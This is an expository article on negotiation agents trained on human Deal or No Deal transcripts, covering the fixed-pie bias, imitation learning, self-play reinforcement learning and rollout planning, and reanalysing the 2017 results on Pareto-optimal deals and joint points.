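# Negotiation agents trained on human transcripts: haggling, missed trades across issues, and the effects of reinforcement learning and planning

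## How bargaining over several items works and how models learn it from transcripts

A negotiation agent is a program that bargains with a person or another program, usually by exchanging typed messages in ordinary language. Since 2017, researchers have built many such agents by training language models, which predict text word by word, on transcripts of written negotiations between people. Much of this work uses two collections: Deal or No Deal, in which pairs of strangers divide books, hats and balls, and CaSiNo, in which pairs divide supplies for a camping trip. In both, the two sides value the goods differently and neither is shown the other's values, so a pair can often do better than splitting everything evenly. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent has learned to find the better deal or only to make demands and concede.

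### Claiming and trading

When a buyer and a seller have only the price to settle, every dollar that one gains comes from the other. This is distributive bargaining, in which each side tries to claim more of a total that both treat as fixed. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003), a short article for practitioners, gives the example of haggling over jewellery in a bazaar and argues that only a small percentage of negotiations have this form. Organisations dealing with each other usually negotiate delivery, service, financing and timing as well as price.

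Extra issues help because the two sides seldom give them the same relative importance. A supplier who can deliver early at little cost may offer that to a customer who badly needs it, and ask for a better price in return. In a cross-issue trade like this, which negotiation researchers also call logrolling or an integrative trade, each side gives up what it values less for what it values more. The distinction between "distributive" and "integrative" goes back to Walton and McKersie's study of labour negotiations. *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust* recounts that they described the two as processes within collective negotiation, so the same talks can involve both.

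### A deal over books and hats

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) includes a conversation in which a person and a trained agent work out a trade. They have three books, three hats and one ball to divide. For the person, a book is worth 2 points, a hat 1 and the ball 1. For the agent, a book is worth 1 point, a hat 2 and the ball 1. All the items together are worth 10 points to each side, and neither can see the other's values.

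Both begin by asking for the books and the hats. The person then insists on the books and at least one other item, and the agent offers one book and the ball, which would give the person 3 points and the agent 8. Finally, the person proposes to take all the books and leave everything else to the agent. The agent accepts this trade, which gives the person 6 points and the agent 7.

A pair that split each kind of item as evenly as possible might have given the person two books and a hat, worth 5 points, and the agent one book, two hats and the ball, worth 6. If the person then trades the hat for the agent's book, each loses 1 point and gains 2, which raises their totals to 6 and 7.

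Two measures show what the two sides miss with the near-even split. The first is their joint points, A(d) + B(d), where A(d) and B(d) are the two sides' scores under a division d. The second is whether the division is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could score higher under another division without the other scoring lower. Formally, d is Pareto-optimal if no other possible division d′ has A(d′) ≥ A(d) and B(d′) ≥ B(d) with at least one strictly greater.

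| Person receives | Agent receives | Scores | Joint points | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 books | 3 hats, ball | 6 and 7 | 13 | Yes |
| 2 books, 1 hat | 1 book, 2 hats, ball | 5 and 6 | 11 | No |
| 1 book | 2 books, 3 hats, ball | 2 and 9 | 11 | Yes |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 and 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 hats, ball | 3 books | 4 and 3 | 7 | No |

This pair can reach at most 13 joint points, which happens when no item goes to the side that values it less. Any division with the highest possible joint points must also be Pareto-optimal, since a change that helped one side without hurting the other would raise the sum. But a Pareto-optimal division can fall short of the maximum. If the person takes everything, the agent can gain only by receiving an item that the person also values, so the division is Pareto-optimal even though it yields only 10 joint points. Eight of the 32 possible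 divisions in this example are Pareto-optimal, and their joint points range from 10 to 13. A rise in the share of Pareto-optimal deals may therefore mean that agents trade more, or only that their deals have become more lopsided.

How much the two measures differ depends on the values. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models over many conversational turns, describes another Deal or No Deal scenario, with three books, one hat and two balls. The trained agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing; its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Neither side loses points if the partner gets the hat and the agent gets the books. Every Pareto-optimal division includes that exchange and totals 16 points, so in this scenario counting Pareto-optimal deals is the same as counting completed trades. The balls are worth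 the same to both sides, so bargaining over them is purely distributive.

Failed negotiations complicate both measures. In Deal or No Deal, a walkaway (a negotiation that ends without a deal) scores zero for both sides. Each walkaway lowers average joint points if the average includes all negotiations, but has no effect if it includes only agreed deals. The percentage of Pareto-optimal deals that Lewis and colleagues report covers only agreed deals, so an agent can score well on it even if it drives away half its partners.

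### The fixed-pie bias in people

People look for a trade only if they suspect that the two sides value the items differently, and they often start by assuming the opposite. The fixed-pie bias is the assumption that the other side wants the same things in the same order, so any gain for one side is a loss for the other. In the example above, a person with this bias would suppose that the agent also values books at 2 and hats at 1. If that were true, every division would total 10 points and no trade would benefit both sides.

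*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) used two studies to compare what negotiators believed about the other party's interests with how well they did. Most began by assuming that the other party's interests were completely opposed to their own. Many then learned otherwise, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), by the same researchers, analysed what people said while thinking aloud during a negotiation. It identified six ways in which the perceptions of biased negotiators differed from those of more accurate ones after five minutes. The bias in these studies is a starting assumption that conversation can correct, so a transcript used to train a model may record the correction as well as the mistake.

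Bazerman describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues. Both parties wanted the same outcome on two of them, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Some who did agree believed that they had beaten the other side on the point. The 39% gives little idea of how often people would miss a trade such as the exchange of books for hats, because in a trade each side gives up something it would like to keep, whereas on a compatible issue nobody has to give anything up. Thompson and Hastie also found that the two errors, assuming a fixed sum and overlooking a shared preference, appeared to be unrelated.

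The largest synthesis, *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996), is a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 32 experiments. It found that people with compatible interests commonly settled for an outcome that was worse for both sides than another that was readily available. People sometimes did this even when they realised that their interests agreed, so mistaken beliefs about the other side's interests cannot be the whole explanation, even for human negotiators.

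Bazerman also cites a 1990 experiment in which Connie Stillinger and Lee Ross asked two groups to assess an arms reduction proposal. Among those who believed it came from the Soviet leader Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union; among those who believed President Reagan had initiated it, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet side. Bazerman connects this with the fixed-pie mindset, the assumption that whatever the opponent offers must be good for the opponent and so bad for us. Plain distrust of the Soviet government would produce much the same answers, so the result is weaker evidence of that mindset than answers to a direct question about the other side's priorities. If the effect carries over to ordinary bargaining, though, a good trade may fail even after somebody proposes it, because the listener values it less when it comes from the opponent.

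Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale (1983), in *Integrative bargaining in a competitive market*, set up an open market in which buyers and sellers could negotiate with as many others as they could fit into a set time. Integrative bargaining increased as the participants gained experience. Thompson (1990), in *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance*, found that experience improved performance only when it came from tasks that offered potential for logrolling.

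Later work has debated the bias's mechanism and scope more than its existence. Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft (1995), in *"Fixed Pie" a la Mode*, noted that researchers agreed that fixed-pie expectations lead to poor deals but disagreed on how. One possible explanation is motivation. In *Unfixing the fixed pie* (2000), negotiators who were held accountable for how they bargained had weaker fixed-pie perceptions and reached more integrative agreements, which suggests that people can see past the bias when they have a reason to think harder. *Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (2014) instead proposes, based on three experiments, that people use their own priorities to estimate the other side's and ignore what the other side really wants.

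The strength of fixed-pie perceptions also depends on the setting. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) compared negotiations over interests, intellectual problems, and questions of value, and found stronger fixed-pie perceptions when interests were at stake. *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations* reports, from three studies, that people hold the assumption more strongly in two-party talks than in talks with more parties. We would therefore expect the bias to be strong when two strangers divide goods for points. But these findings don't establish how often the people in a particular set of transcripts missed a trade, which requires examining their deals.

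### How a model learns to bargain

The simplest method is imitation. Lewis and colleagues turned each conversation into two training examples, one from each person's point of view. An example contains the items on offer, that person's values, the messages, each labeled with its writer, and the final division. The model takes in the values and the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training on thousands of conversations repeatedly adjusts the model slightly to make the word the person wrote more probable. In a new negotiation, the trained model receives new items and values and writes its messages one word at a time by sampling from these probabilities.

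This procedure doesn't use the score, so a message from somebody who ended with 9 points counts as much as one from somebody who ended with 4. An imitation model learns how people with certain item values tend to write and what they tend to agree to. It also has to learn from examples alone that a high number beside the books should go with a request for books. If it imitated people perfectly, it would trade about as often as they do in the transcripts. Errors in imitation could make it miss trades that those people made.

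Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the outcomes of its negotiations. The agent usually starts as an imitation model and then negotiates many times with a practice partner, often a frozen copy of that model, in an arrangement called self-play. After each conversation, a program computes a reward from how the items were divided. Training makes the words the agent chose in that conversation more probable if the reward beats the agent's recent average and less probable if it falls short. This step doesn't require examples of good messages, but someone has to choose the reward, which may be the agent's own score, the joint points or something else.

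Planning by simulation uses the score to choose messages without further training. Before each turn, the program draws several candidate messages from the model. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation several times, using the model's own predictions as the partner's replies. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout. The program averages the scores from each candidate's rollouts and sends the candidate with the highest average.

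Both methods depend heavily on the partner used for practice or simulated replies, as the books-and-hats example can show. Suppose the agent can open by proposing the trade, which is worth 7 points to it, or by demanding all the books and hats, which is worth 9 and leaves its partner the ball. Assume for simplicity that the partner always accepts the trade and that a refused demand ends the negotiation with nothing for either side. The demand then scores higher on average if the partner accepts it more than seven times out of nine, or about 78% of the time. An agent rewarded for its own score should therefore learn to make the demand if its partner yields easily and to propose the trade if its partner often refuses. If the reward is joint points, the trade is better at any rate of acceptance, because it yields 13 points and the demand at most 10.

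An agent can thus get better at its assigned goal without getting better at finding joint gains. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) measures an agent's own payoff separately from the pair's combined payoff. An agent may outscore its opponent even when the two leave points unclaimed.

### Where a missed trade could come from

Suppose a trained agent settles for a deal worth 5 and 6 to the two sides when one worth 6 and 7 was available. A common explanation is that it copied people with a fixed-pie bias. If so, the people in the transcripts must miss such trades about as often as the model does, and training on transcripts of more skilful negotiators should produce a better agent.

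The model could also be the cause. It may ask for items without regard to their value to it, accept a poor offer because acceptances are common in the transcripts, or mix up who gets which items. In that case, the people in the transcripts would reach better deals than the model does, and a more capable model trained on the same data should narrow the gap. If the reward is the cause, reinforcement learning should raise the agent's own score while joint points stay flat or fall, and changing the reward or practice partner should change the deals even with the same transcripts.

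These causes can operate together, and it is rarely possible to distinguish them from the final division alone. A missed trade also doesn't show that a model has the fixed-pie bias, which in psychology is a belief about what the other side wants. A program can arrive at a near-even split without estimating the other side's values at all. The obvious first step is to compare the people in a set of transcripts with a model trained only to imitate them, using the same task and the same measure of a good deal.

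## 2017: What a model learned by imitating Deal or No Deal dialogues

For a 2017 paper, Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. They measured the people's deals and the network's in the same way. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, 76.9% of the people's deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 49.6% when the network negotiated with a copy of itself.

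### The people and their deals

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair had a pool of five to seven items to divide. The researchers drew the private values at random under three rules: the whole pool was worth 10 points to each person, every item was worth something to at least one of them, and some items were worth something to both. The third rule prevents both people from scoring 10. But the rules don't guarantee that a trade exists. If a draw gave both people the same values, every division would count as Pareto-optimal, so the 76.9% may include some deals that took no skill, and the same is true of the network's score.

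Each pair wrote messages until one person marked the deal as done. Both then entered the division separately, and conflicting entries scored zero for both. After ten turns they could also give up, again for zero points. Pairs agreed in 80.1% of cases. Conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words. The corpus covers 2,236 scenarios (combinations of items and values), and the researchers kept 252 of them out of training to test the network on unseen scenarios.

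Workers earned 15 cents per conversation and another 5 cents for a maximal score. If "maximal" meant all 10 points, a worker who traded up from 5 points to 6 earned nothing extra, and the easiest way to make more money was to finish quickly and start another task. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) argue that poor incentives lead crowd workers to choose short, easy negotiations. They add that anonymous people who never meet again bargain in less varied ways than people do in real life. Workers had little reason to look for trades, so their scores are a fairly undemanding human baseline.

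The conversations are also plain. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the camping corpus, reports that most dialogues in games like this one are merely an exchange of offers, such as "i want the ball and 2 books", partly because the items have no context. Nobody in the game has a reason to need a hat, so there is little to discuss except who gets it. Small talk, questions about preferences and arguments from need are largely missing. The vocabulary is correspondingly small. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) counts 2,719 different words in the Deal or No Deal corpus and 13,928 in its own collection of 6,682 dialogues about second-hand goods.

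People who exchange only offers can still reach a good trade. The description of the corpus on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, includes a human conversation about dividing three books, one hat and two balls. The hat was worth 8 points to the first person, each ball was worth 1, and the books were worth nothing. The hat was worth 3 points to the partner, each ball 2 and each book 1. The partner asked for the hat and both balls. The first person replied that they wanted the hat and the partner could have the rest, and the partner agreed. They scored 8 and 7, and no other division of these items gives a joint total as high as 15. Each person's offers gave the other some idea of what they wanted, so they could find this trade without mentioning points.

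### How the network worked

Lewis and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a running summary in the form of a list of numbers. Their model combined several of these:

1. One network read six numbers, the count and the value of each type of item, and condensed them into a summary of the agent's goals.
2. A second network read the conversation word by word. At each step it combined the previous word, its summary of the conversation so far and the summary of the goals to predict the next word. The researchers fed in the goals again at every word to help the network connect what it wrote with what the items were worth.
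3. When the conversation ended, a classifier read the whole of it in both directions, weighted the words by how much they mattered to the outcome, and predicted how many of each item each side would receive. It then chose the most probable division that gave every item to exactly one side.

The second network learned to predict both its own words and its partner's, with markers to show who was writing. In a live negotiation, it generated its own turns and took the partner's as input. It generated the partner's turns only in rollouts.

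Training minimised a loss with one part for the words and one for the final deal:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | x₀, …, x_T, g)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, g for the agent's goals, xₜ for the word at position t in a conversation that ends at position T, and oⱼ for the six numbers that describe the final division. The sums run over all training conversations. A word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it 0.05, so training raises the probability of whatever the person wrote. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives each number in the final deal half the weight of a word.

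The loss leaves out the score, and its first part weights all words equally, so a bad prediction of "two" is penalized as much as an equally bad prediction of "thanks". But writing "two" instead of "one" can change an agent's score a great deal, as Yarats and Lewis (2017) point out in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. Perhaps a handful of the 50 or so words in a conversation determine who gets what, and the network had to learn from those few how requests depend on values.

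The network was tiny by later standards. It summarized the conversation so far in 128 numbers and learned English only from these dialogues, but it learned their style well. Its perplexity on the test conversations was 5.47, meaning that its uncertainty about each word was equivalent to a choice between five or six equally likely words. It was worse at predicting which message a person would send. When the researchers ranked all 2,083 different human messages in the test set by the probability the network gave them, the message the person had written came 522nd on average. A random ranking would have put it at about 1,042nd.

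In self-play, 76% of the network's messages appeared word for word in the training data, and nearly all the new ones the researchers examined were fluent. People also repeat each other's sentences in a game with so few words, but the paper gives no equivalent figure for them, so we can't tell whether the network repeated sentences more often than people do. An agent can also use a person's sentence at the wrong moment, such as by replying "Deal" to a bad offer.

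### Deals with a copy and with people

Lewis and colleagues tested the network against a copy of itself and against new workers on Mechanical Turk, most of whom seemed not to realise their partner was a machine. The figures for joint points and for the share of all negotiations that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal come from simple arithmetic on their results.

| Pair | Agreed | Pareto-optimal, among agreed deals | Pareto-optimal, among all negotiations | Joint points per agreed deal |
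|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (corpus) | 80.1% | 76.9% | 61.6% | 12.0 or 15.0 |
| Network and its copy | 87.9% | 49.6% | 43.6% | 12.4 |
| Network and a person | 76.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% | 13.8 |

The network agreed with its copy more often than people agreed with each other. Even if the extra agreements were all poor deals that people would have refused, they were too few to explain the network's lower Pareto rate. If the network had failed to agree as often as people did, and had dropped only deals that were not Pareto-optimal, its Pareto rate would have risen from 49.6% to about 54%, still more than 20 percentage points below the human rate.

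Joint points are harder to compare, because the paper gives people's average score as 6.0 without stating whether failed negotiations count as zero. If they don't, people made 12.0 joint points per agreed deal, slightly fewer than the network and its copy, even though far more of their deals were Pareto-optimal. If they do, people made about 15.0, which looks too high. Nearly a quarter of the human deals were improvable, and Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) calculated in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that perfect play would average 15 joint points in their version of the game, which has almost the same rules. He and colleagues later had new workers play each other at the same task and reported scores of 5.5 and 5.3 with 78% agreement. If those scores count failures as zero, the pairs made a little under 14 joint points per agreed deal, which is between the two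 estimates. People therefore probably did better than the network's 12.4, but the Pareto rate is more reliable evidence.

The last row of the table gives the results when a person replaced the copy. Joint points per agreed deal rose from 12.4 to 13.8. The entire gain went to the network's partner, whose score rose from 6.2 to 7.6, while the network scored 6.2 in both cases. People refused more deals than the copy did, which removes some bad ones from the average. But the share of all negotiations that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal also rose, from 43.6% to 50.6%, so people must have reached some efficient deals that the copy would have missed. With failures counted as zero, the network averaged 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. Their joint average of 10.5 was slightly below the 10.9 that the network and its copy reached, because more of the negotiations with people ended without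 a deal.

He and colleagues reran the 2017 code, trained only by imitation. It scored 4.7 against people's 5.0, and 70% of the negotiations ended in agreement. On the same reading of the scores, that is again a little under 14 joint points per agreed deal, practically the same as two people achieved in their study. Together, the two experiments suggest that one human negotiator was enough to recover most of the missing joint points in the deals that closed.

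### Why it missed deals that people found

People missed efficient deals in 23.1% of their agreements and the network in 50.4%, whereas simple copying would have produced similar rates. Even if the network had reproduced every human miss, imitation of human faults would account for less than half of its failures. Imitation could account for more, though, since a habit that does little harm in people may do more when both sides share it. A partner who proposes a trade can make up for a person who accepts too readily, but not when both sides are copies of a model with that habit.

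The 2017 experiment therefore rules out the claim that the network only reproduced human haggling. It doesn't show how much each other cause contributed to the rest of the network's behavior, because Lewis and colleagues tested one imitation model, trained on one corpus, with one way of choosing words. Later studies of the same dialogues varied some of these conditions.

Lewis and colleagues described their imitation models as "overly willing to compromise". The scores against people fit that description, since the network averaged 6.2 points per agreed deal and the person 7.6. But willingness to compromise doesn't by itself explain the low Pareto rate, because even a very lopsided deal can be Pareto-optimal. When Kwon and colleagues trained an imitation model on a less varied part of the corpus, with many more acceptances, the model became passive and scored well below its partner, yet its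 deals were often Pareto-optimal.

One possible explanation is that the agent accepts too early, before the offers have shown what each side wants. Suppose that in the earlier scenario with three books, three hats and one ball, the person opens by asking for all the books and hats. If the agent says "deal", the person scores 9 and the agent gets only the ball, worth 1. If they had swapped the ball for one of the hats, the agent would have scored 2 and the person would still have scored 9, because the person values a hat and the ball equally. People make opening demands without knowing the other side's values, so accepting one immediately leaves no chance to improve on it.

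Lewis and colleagues suggested that an imitation model might do this because there are many more ways to make a counter-offer than to write an acceptance, so an acceptance tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer. Suppose that people in a certain position accept 30% of the time and otherwise make one of 20 counter-offers, each 3.5% of the time. "Deal" is the most probable message even though people usually carry on bargaining. A model that sampled messages at these rates would still accept only 30% of the time. But the researchers sharpened the probabilities before sampling. For each word, they in effect squared the probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, which makes likely words likelier. Applied to whole messages in the example, the same operation would raise the acceptance rate from 30% to 79%. The real network sharpened one word at a time, and many counter-offers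 begin with the same "i", so the effect on it may have been much weaker or even reversed. Running the same network without sharpening would have shown how the sharpening changed its acceptance rate.

Some evidence suggests that the network did settle quickly. Its conversations with people lasted 5.3 turns, compared with 6.6 between two people in the corpus. He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reran the code, with 5.0 turns against 5.8 for two people. They attributed it to how often phrases like "deal" and "I can do that" occur in negotiations. In one of their sample conversations, the model asks for the books and the hat. The person offers it one book and a ball instead, and the model replies "ok", giving up the hat and one of the books for a ball it hadn't asked for.

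Shorter conversations can still score higher. Yarats and Lewis trained a different imitation model on the same corpus, and its conversations with people averaged 3.1 turns, against 4.0 for a word-by-word network like the one from 2017. It scored slightly higher, 5.42 against 5.30. Accepting early hurts a model's score only if the offer is poor, so the effect depends on how well the model judges offers by its own values for the items.

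The network and its copy averaged 12.4 joint points. A negotiator that divided the items without regard to anyone's values would average 10, because exchanging the two sides' values turns a total of, say, 13 into 7, and either arrangement is equally likely. Perfect play averages about 15, according to a calculation by Liao and colleagues. The network's score was about halfway between the two, so it had learned only a loose connection between values and requests. Its score was also below 13.2, the average for Pareto-optimal outcomes in the same calculation.

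Yarats and Lewis provide the best evidence that the corpus contained more about strategy than the original network learned. Their model first chose one of 50 learned codes for what the next message should achieve, then wrote a message to match. It learned the codes by predicting what came later in the conversation, including the deal. It was trained on the same data, and still only to predict what people did. Playing against the word-by-word network, this model averaged 6.75 points, while a copy of that network averaged 5.33. In 1,000 conversations with another imitation model that lacked the codes, it sent stock replies such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times, while the other model sent them 815 times. Of the distinct messages it wrote, 60% did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% for the other model.

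Changing the model made a large difference even though the data stayed the same, so the transcripts were probably not the only problem. But the 6.75 is one side's score. Yarats and Lewis report neither Pareto rates nor the partner's points, so their model may have learned to take more from a weak opponent without finding more trades. The results with people suggest this, because the model's advantage shrank to 0.12 points (5.42 versus 5.30) when it played them, while people playing each other averaged 6.64.

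The plain language of the corpus is a weaker explanation. People found efficient deals most of the time using the same few words, so the words were sufficient for trading, though they may have been poor material for learning. A person who reads "i want the hat and you can have the rest" can infer that the writer cares little about the books and balls. The network could learn only that such a message often follows certain numbers and earlier messages. If people had written "the books are worth nothing to me", the connection between the message and the writer's values would have been easier to learn. Testing this would require a second corpus of richer conversations on the same task, which the 2017 study did not have.

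There is also some evidence that the transcripts are to blame. Kwon and colleagues trained an imitation model on the full corpus, and it scored lower than the people it negotiated with. They concluded that people bargain harder than the corpus suggests. If so, the workers in 2017 were unusually soft bargainers, perhaps because of the pay, and the model copied them. But a model would also have lost to people if it fell short of the workers it imitated, and the comparison between 49.6% and 76.9% shows that at least one imitation model did fall well short of them.

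If the small network was the main problem, a more capable model should have narrowed the gap. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a far larger language model from OpenAI, on 300 negotiations from this corpus, all of which had ended with points for the players. With failures counted as zero, it averaged 5.3 points against a copy of itself and 4.8 against people, close to the 2017 network's scores of about 5.4 and 4.7. The similar scores could mean that the data held both models back, but GPT-3.5 was trained on only about 5% of the corpus. It may also have traded better in the negotiations it closed, because an average that includes failures can stay the same while the agreed deals improve.

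## 2017: What self-play training and simulated look-ahead changed on the same task

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making their imitation network bargain better without collecting more transcripts. In self-play reinforcement learning, the network practised against a frozen copy of itself. Planning with rollouts changed only how the network chose its messages. Against the imitation model, both methods raised the agent's score and the share of Pareto-optimal deals. Against people, completed deals also improved, but more people walked away. When failed negotiations counted as zero, only planning without reinforcement learning kept joint points at the imitation model's level.

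### Practice against a frozen copy

The agent and its practice partner both started as copies of the imitation network, but only the agent learned. Its reward was its own score out of 10, regardless of the partner's score, or zero if the two sides stated different divisions at the end.

After each conversation, the program computed a weight for every word that the agent had written:

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

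Here r is the agent's score in that conversation, μ is the running average of its scores so far, T is the length of the conversation and t is the word's position in it. The discount factor γ, which the researchers set to 0.95, gives more weight to later words. The program then moved the network's parameters θ a small step in this direction:

Σₜ R(xₜ) ∇θ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g)

The sum covers only the agent's own words, and g again stands for its goals. The gradient ∇θ log p is the direction in which the word's probability rises fastest, so words with positive weights become more likely in similar situations and words with negative weights less likely. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

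Suppose the agent has averaged 6 points so far and now scores 9. The last word of the conversation gets a weight of 3, a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1, and the first word of a 50-word conversation gets about 0.2. The opening messages, where a negotiator might find out what the other side wants, therefore get little credit for a good deal. The researchers did not report how other discount factors would change the result.

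In this example, a failed negotiation gives every word a negative weight, reaching −6 at the end, twice the size of the positive weight from a score of 9. Training therefore discouraged failure, but the agent got little practice avoiding it because its partner, the imitation model, walked away less often than people do.

After every four of these updates, the researchers made one ordinary imitation update on a batch of 16 human examples, to pull the network's wording back towards English. The whole practice phase took 4,086 simulated conversations, fewer than the corpus contains. In *Deal of No Deal*, the slides for a talk about the project, Lewis says the training produced a much more aggressive negotiator and was sensitive to its settings.

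### Choosing a message by simulating the rest of the conversation

The second method used the score only when choosing what to write. Before each turn, the program sampled 10 candidate messages and simulated five endings for each. The network's classifier predicted the final division for every ending. The program multiplied the agent's score for that division by the probability the classifier gave it, averaged the five results for each candidate, and sent the candidate with the highest average.

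In symbols, the value of a candidate message u is R(u) = E[r(o) · p(o | x₀, …, x_T, g)], where o is the predicted division and the average runs over simulated endings that start with u. The points r(o) are multiplied by the probability of that division because the two sides score nothing if they enter different divisions. An ending worth 9 points counts as 8.1 if the classifier assigns the predicted division a probability of 90%, and as 4.5 if it assigns 50%.

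Lewis and colleagues illustrate the method with a partner who offers the agent one book and wants everything else. If the agent accepts, it gets 1 point in both simulated endings. If it refuses and says it needs all three hats, the simulated partner gives in in one ending, which earns the agent 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, which earns it 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points, so the agent sends that message.

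Board-game programs had already used similar planning. Facebook, whose research laboratory ran the project, said in a June 2017 post that nobody had applied it to language because there are too many possible messages. Sampling a short list first makes the problem manageable, but it limits the planner to messages the network might have sent anyway, so planning can't find a trade that the network never proposes. A trade that the network proposes once in 20 turns will appear among 10 samples about 40% of the time.

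The same post says the agents build "mental models" of the other side, which somewhat overstates what they did. The network that wrote the agent's messages also wrote the simulated replies, and it was given the agent's values but not the partner's. It could account for what a partner wanted only to the extent that it had learned to connect earlier messages with later ones. It had learned how partners respond from the same transcripts as the frozen practice partner, so both methods relied on much the same model of the other side.

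### Results against the imitation model

The researchers tested four agents on scenarios they had kept out of training: the imitation model and the same model after reinforcement learning, each with and without rollouts. The joint points in the table are sums of the scores Lewis and colleagues report.

| Agent, against the imitation model | Agreed | Agent's and partner's points per agreed deal | Joint points per agreed deal | Joint points, failures as zero | Pareto-optimal, among agreed deals |
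|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 6.2 and 6.2 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 7.9 and 4.7 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | 92.9% | 7.9 and 5.5 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 63.7% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 94.4% | 8.8 and 4.5 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 74.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of Pareto-optimal deals by 9 percentage points but raised the two sides' combined score by only 0.2 points per deal. The agent gained 1.7 points and its partner lost 1.5, so almost nine-tenths of the agent's gain came from its partner. The 0.2 is uncertain because it is calculated from four scores rounded to one decimal place, and rounding alone could make the true difference anything from zero to 0.4.

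In the earlier example with three books, three hats and a ball, the near-even split could be improved. If one agent instead takes everything except one book, the deal is Pareto-optimal, but the total is still 11. An agent that simply claims more will often end up with divisions like this, because once it holds nearly everything it values, few changes to the deal would help its partner without hurting the agent itself.

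Lewis and colleagues interpret the higher Pareto rates as evidence that the agents explored the possible deals better. The joint points do little to support that interpretation for reinforcement learning alone, but the evidence is stronger for rollouts. The agent with rollouts scored the same 7.9 per deal as the reinforcement-trained agent, but its partner kept 5.5 points instead of 4.7, and joint points rose by a full point over the imitation model. Both methods aimed only at the agent's own score, so the partner's extra 0.8 points were a by-product. Perhaps the planner, which compared several replies to each offer, more often found one that gave away items the agent didn't need, while reinforcement learning taught the agent to demand more in general, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

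Adding reinforcement learning to rollouts raised the Pareto rate by another 11 percentage points, to 74.8%, but joint points did not rise. The combined agent came close to the 76.9% rate of the people in the corpus, but its deals divided the points very unequally. Its partner made 4.5 points per deal, less than the 5 either side could expect on average from dividing the items without regard to their values.

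The rollout result also bears on whether the imitation model's faults came from the people it copied. The planner used the same network with no further training, yet it found deals worth an extra joint point when it compared its own candidate messages. The network could therefore already write better messages than those it usually sent, so the imitation model missed at least some points because of how it chose what to say. The test favoured the planner, though, because its opponent was the same network it used to simulate replies.

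### Results against people

The researchers then had the four agents negotiate with workers on Mechanical Turk, whom they told that the partner was another person.

| Agent, against people | Agreed | Agent's and person's points per agreed deal | Joint points per agreed deal | Joint points, failures as zero | Pareto-optimal, among agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 and 7.6 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 66.2% |
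| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 and 7.5 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 72.1% | 7.1 and 7.4 | 14.5 | 10.6 | 78.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 57.2% | 8.0 and 7.1 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 82.4% |

The deals that closed got better with each row, but the average negotiation did not. When the combined agent replaced the imitation model, agreement fell from 76.5% to 57.2%. At the imitation model's 13.8 joint points per deal, that fall would have lowered the average by about 2.7 points per negotiation, and the better deals recovered less than one of those points. At its lower agreement rate, the combined agent would have needed about 18.4 joint points per deal to match the imitation model's average of 10.5 per negotiation. Since the two sides can never both score 10, nearly every deal would have had to give both of them almost everything they wanted.

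The deals that closed may also have come from easier scenarios. A stubborn agent can take what it wants and still leave the person with plenty if the two sides value very different things, but it leaves little if they want the same things, and the person may then prefer to walk away. Failed negotiations would therefore mostly remove scenarios with small totals from the average, and the average deal would improve even if the agent had learned nothing about trading.

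A similar calculation works for the Pareto rate. Of all the imitation model's negotiations with people, 50.6% ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. If harder bargaining had found no new efficient deals and had only turned inefficient ones into failures, the combined agent's Pareto rate would have been about 88% at its agreement rate of 57.2%, above its actual 82.4%. For reinforcement learning alone, the same assumption gives about 75%, against an actual 69.1%. Losing inefficient deals could therefore explain the whole improvement in both cases.

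It can't account for the improvement when rollouts were used alone, because on the same assumption the Pareto rate would have reached only about 70%, not 78.3%. Of all negotiations, including those that failed, 56.5% ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, about 6 percentage points more than with the imitation model. This is the best evidence in the 2017 experiment that one of the methods helped an agent and a person find efficient deals they would otherwise have missed. The evidence is modest because the paper gives no margins of error, and joint points with failures counted barely rose, from 10.5 to 10.6.

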